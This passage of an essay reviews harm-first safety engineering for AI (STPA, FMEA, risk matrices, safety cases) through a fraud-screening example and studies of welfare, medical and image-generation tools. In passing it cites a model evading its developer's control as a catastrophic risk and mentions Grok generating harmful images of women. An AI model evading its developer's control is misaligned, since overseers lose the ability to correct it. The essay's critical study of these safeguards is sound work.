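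To be useful, an audit also has to affect decisions. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a security audit is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. They suggest that the findings might still help a whistleblower, but then the public's protection depends on how well whistleblowing works.

In one respect these laws do better than many of the standards for cars and aircraft, because their requirements address harm to the public from the start. The catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers include a model evading its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon, whose victims would mostly be people who had never used the model.

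The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is high, however, and it applies to each incident separately. If a model contributed to 20 separate attacks that killed ten people each, no single attack would reach the threshold, despite 200 deaths in total. The duty to report incidents is somewhat wider, since it includes a single injury if a developer loses control of a model, but it would not have covered the women in Grok's pictures either.

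Lawmakers had reasons to set the threshold high. A narrow law is easier to pass and enforce, and ordinary criminal and civil law still applies to smaller harms. A developer can also include more in its framework than the law requires, but the people with most reason to ask for that are seldom consulted. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of how American AI companies consult outsiders, which found that the companies mainly sought commercially useful concerns, usually began consulting late in development, and rarely included people who were affected by a product without using it.

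## Methods that start from the harm, and how they have fared in trials

Engineers can start by listing the harms they want to prevent, then work out how the system could cause them, and only then write requirements and tests. An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework starts instead from what the developer promised. Researchers have tried several harm-first methods on AI systems, but they have mostly studied whether analysts can use the methods and what hazards they find, not whether fewer people get hurt afterwards.

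### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which engineers have used in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space programme. They treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. A controller is any person, organisation or program that can act on something and receives feedback about the result. The analysis has four steps:

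1. Analysts list the losses, meaning harm to things that people value, and derive the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who can instruct whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They go through each instruction and look for unsafe control actions. A controller might give an instruction when it shouldn't, fail to give one, give it too early or too late, or let it run for the wrong length of time.
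4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write constraints to prevent it.

According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts can write constraints by inverting the hazards. If the hazard is a lift moving with its doors open, the constraint is that the lift must not move with its doors open. Analysts don't have to estimate how likely anything is, which helps with new systems that have no accident record.

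### A fraud-screening tool, worked through

In an invented city, a program gives every benefit claim a score for fraud risk. Each month, officers investigate the 200 claims with the highest scores and suspend payment for six weeks while they do so. The city's analysts begin with two losses:

- The city pays benefits to someone who isn't entitled to them.
- An honest claimant loses benefits.

Both losses lead testers to measure accuracy. They run old claims through the program and count the frauds it missed and the honest claimants it flagged. If 120 of 200 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent, the testers report that 60% of the flags were right, and the engineers try to reduce the 80 that were wrong.

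One analyst then adds a third loss, in which a person not under investigation loses income. Many claims support more than one person, because the city pays a couple's benefits together or sends part of a claimant's money to a former partner as child support. When an officer suspends the claim, all these payments stop.

The hazard is that the city withholds money from someone it isn't investigating. In the control structure, the program recommends claims to an officer, who instructs the payment system, and claimants can call a helpline. The analysts find two unsafe control actions: an officer may suspend a claim that also pays other people, or may lift the suspension too late.

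The analysts then look for causes. The officer's screen names only the claimant, so the officer may not know that anyone else depends on the money. The partner has no case number, so the helpline can't log the call. The analysts write two constraints:

- The payment system shall not stop payments to anyone who is not under investigation.
- If such a payment does stop, the city shall detect this and restore it within two working days.

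The table shows how the tests change.

| Loss | What testers check | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The city pays someone who isn't entitled | How many known frauds the program flags | Old claims with known outcomes |
| An honest claimant loses benefits | How many flagged claims were honest | Old claims with known outcomes |
| A person not under investigation loses income | Whether a partner's money still arrives after a suspension, how quickly the city restores it if not, and whether the partner can report the problem | Test households in the payment system, then real payment records |

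The tests in the last row hardly involve the scoring program. Suppose 90 of the 200 suspended claims each support one other person, who loses €150 a week. Over six weeks, these people lose €81,000 in total. If the engineers raise the share of correct flags from 60% to 95% and the households are otherwise similar, about 90 people still lose the same amount, because the partner of someone who did commit fraud also needs money for food.

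Real fraud detection has done much worse damage. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. Dobbe argues that the authorities lacked an adequate "process model", an understanding of what they were trying to control. It should have included how a wrong accusation would affect a family's finances and health. This diagnosis is plausible, but it was made in hindsight. An STPA would have helped only if the analysts had listed those losses and officials had acted on the results.

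### Operating domains and the risk matrix

STPA can produce a long list of unsafe actions without showing which to fix first. Khlaaf proposes a framework that ranks hazards. It begins with an "operational design domain", a term from driverless cars for the conditions engineers designed the car to handle, such as highways in clear weather.

For other AI systems, Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors look for hazards in combinations of these. They rate each hazard's severity from 1 (which includes deaths) to 4 (no long-term harm), and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

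One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data doesn't properly represent some groups. It may miss cancers on darker skin, and Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The engineers then propose changes and rate the hazard again, repeating until they have removed all undesirable risk.

The rating can depend on how the assessor groups the victims. On Khlaaf's scale, a serious error has a severity of 2 if it affects many people and 3 if it affects a few. An assessor who considered all 90 partners in the fraud example would rate the hazard 2, but one who looked at a single household would rate it 3. Frequency is even harder to estimate, and Khlaaf leaves it outside the paper's scope because finding the probability that an AI system will fail is an open problem.

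Besides customers, Khlaaf's list of people includes the subjects of a model's decisions, people whose data the model uses, and workers who label the data and may have to read hateful material. But the list has no obvious place for the claimant's partner if the program never used the partner's data. Khlaaf encourages assessors to add categories, so they can fill this gap if they notice it.

### Safety cases and the people affected

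A defined domain could also give a company an excuse to ignore harm outside it, as with the car stranded in a flood. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, deal with this by requiring an argument that the system stays safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The template, from the University of York, links four arguments:

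- The ethics argument is about whether deploying the system is just.
- The system argument covers the AI together with its surroundings, including the people who operate it.
- The third argument covers any model built for one purpose, such as recognising pedestrians.
- The fourth covers any general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and the controls on them.

The first of these includes affected people. Its main claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are "equitable across all affected stakeholders". To support this, the company has to show that it has eliminated unacceptable combinations of these, such as a group that bears risk but gets no benefit, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. In the fraud example, the city would have to explain why a claimant's partner should risk six weeks without money. The delivery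 robot company would have to explain why wheelchair users should bear the risks its robots create for them.

The template allows affected people "or their representatives", such as regulators, to accept the trade-offs, so a company could complete the argument without talking to anyone its system might hurt.

In another York proposal, *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) argue that AI safety assessments should include psychological harm, partly because evidence about social media has already led to rules protecting users from such harm. They advise against adding systemic harms, such as AI reinforcing inequality, because current safety methods could not handle them in practice.

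Counting psychological harm would change the fraud example, because a partner who gets all the money back after six weeks may still have spent those weeks afraid of eviction. Although the proposal focuses on users, the same reasoning would cover the women in Grok's images, who were not physically injured. Excluding systemic harm from safety assessments seems reasonable if someone else has to deal with it. The BIG template, for example, deals with inequality in its ethics argument, separately from the engineering.

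### What practitioners thought

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Their study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), covered STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts list the ways each part or step can fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to set priorities.

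The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and the participants then discussed it for about ten. They strongly agreed that both would give their work a useful structure, and several liked the way STPA starts from stakeholders and losses. But one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person.

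These are first impressions from people without safety-engineering expertise, so they are better evidence of demand than of effectiveness. Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they could see concrete evidence that it worked. But researchers can't easily collect such evidence until companies use the method on real products.

### What analysts found

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image systems in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. The lead author then ran three analyses with each method, covering the preparation of training data, the product that contains the model, and artists' use of it. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

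For the training data, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) identified 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups. STPA also identified problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

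The results suggest that analysts can find hazards without knowing much about the model's inner workings. No trial included a comparison group that had the same information and hours but used ordinary brainstorming, so the results don't show that the methods work better.

The researchers based their list of losses on what the artists and developers valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The list did not include harm to a person shown in an image. The FMEA did identify non-consensual sexual images as a possible result of poor filtering, and mentioned the effects on mental health. But in the STPA of the finished product, the researchers linked the hazard of generating an unsafe image only to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. An analyst could follow every step correctly and still treat a picture like those Grok made as a problem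 for the artist and the company.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) later adapted STPA for AI and tried it on three systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dispenser and a text-to-image tool for making storyboards. They added social harms to the usual losses, so the analysis of the insulin dispenser covered the patient's loss of comfort and autonomy as well as injury. They also found a kind of failure that conventional STPA doesn't usually cover, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

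The discussions about the two medical systems were with developers and researchers, not patients or parents. The work showed that one method could handle three very different kinds of AI, but it didn't test whether hospitals or patients were safer as a result.

### A welfare tool in the Netherlands

The study closest to the fraud example does bring in outsiders. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. Eight people contributed to the study: four from the city, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, which handles citizens' disputes with the city, and two from civil society organisations.

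Six of the eight took part in three-hour mapping workshops. The researchers gave them a draft diagram based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms, and the participants added missing organisations, links and questions. The researchers combined the six marked-up diagrams and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves.

In one scenario, Avola uses outdated information about a citizen, and a caseworker trusts the result because the program "implements the law". The citizen loses benefits and complains, but the city may handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices that the same error keeps happening. The city's own impact assessment gave some support for this worry. When asked how it measured errors, the city replied that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

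De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these scenarios from the public register alone. They found no evidence in the impact assessment that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights, and they did not count wrongful refusals before or after the study. No one took part as a welfare claimant.

### Has anyone measured fewer harms?

None of these studies measured whether fewer people were harmed. The nearest result comes from Habli and colleagues' example of a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard is a sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, because this can cause dangerously low or high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Researchers tested the program on records of past patients and compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done.

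| Source of the dose | Sudden large changes | Share of 2,160 dose changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original program | 756 | 35% |
| Redesigned program | 170 | 8% |

The researchers had redesigned the program by changing the information it used and penalising it during training for large dose changes. This shows that engineers can trace a hazard to a design decision and change the design to address it. But the penalty targeted the same behaviour that the test measured, so an improvement was likely. The figures do not show whether patients would have done better, or whether the program became too slow to change a dose in an emergency.

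*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a more practical success reported by Google. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of service reliability and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for so little work, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the incidents were service failures, not injuries to people.

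NIST launched its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in 2024. It combines tests of the model, red-teaming (in which people try to make the model misbehave) and field testing with ordinary users. Its pilot scenarios involved television spoilers, meal planning and travel information. Field testing can reveal effects that a benchmark would miss, but the participants are all users, so it would not find harm to other people, such as a partner whose benefits stop.

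A direct trial of the fraud tool's new constraints would be feasible. The city could choose half its benefit offices at random to adopt them, then use payment records to count people who lost income while not under investigation. Under the old system, this would happen to about 90 people a month, so the city would not need to wait years for a rare event.

### Objections and replies

Analysts who start from harm can still leave some harms off their list. STPA has no step that would have produced the third loss in the fraud example if nobody had thought of the partner. Its defenders can reply that a list of losses is short and written in ordinary language, so an outsider can read it and point out what is missing, which is much harder with a thousand technical requirements. But this check works only if the analysts show the list to outsiders and take their objections seriously.

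The trials mostly didn't include the people with the most reason to object. De Troya and colleagues defend their use of ombudsmen and civil society groups, who know the system and already act on citizens' behalf. This is a reasonable way to avoid burdening people who are struggling to pay the rent. But representatives have blind spots, and Raji and Dobbe want affected communities to have "meaningful forms of dissent". A few paid interviews with people who had lost benefits would have been a useful check.

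General-purpose models are harder to assess because people can use them for almost anything. Khlaaf would assess each intended use separately, as aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon limited part of their text-to-image analysis to making and publishing a storyboard. Neither approach covers unintended uses. The BIG template adds a separate argument about capabilities that would be dangerous in any setting, but Habli and colleagues say research on such arguments is at an early stage and lacks independent scrutiny. The Nimrod's safety case failed badly, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, even in established industries.

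The time these methods take is a weaker objection, at least for a large company. At 10 to 12 hours per analysis, covering three stages of development for 50 uses would take 1,500 to 1,800 hours, or about one person's working year. The real total would be higher, because these were partial analyses and the figure leaves out gathering information, which for the insulin system involved monthly meetings over eight months. Small public bodies may struggle more. The Dutch city lacked the capacity to involve citizens and civil society in its impact assessment.

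Dobbe, who advocates these methods, warns that they will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". In a control diagram of the fraud tool, the council is at the top and the households are at the bottom, as the thing to be controlled. Whoever draws the diagram decides whose words are instructions and whose are only feedback. An ombudsman's researcher made a related point about the Avola map, calling the link between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on it. Dobbe still supports the methods, but wants analysts to be open about how they affect power and to give vulnerable people a say.

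People who take part in the analysis may not have the power to reject the system. Rismani and colleagues accept that neither STPA nor FMEA can settle whether a technology is good for society. Analysts could protect every partner's income in the invented city and still leave in place a program that singles out poor families for suspicion. In the Netherlands, it took a court ruling to end one such scheme. In 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that SyRI, a government system that built risk profiles to detect fraud, violated the European Convention on Human Rights.
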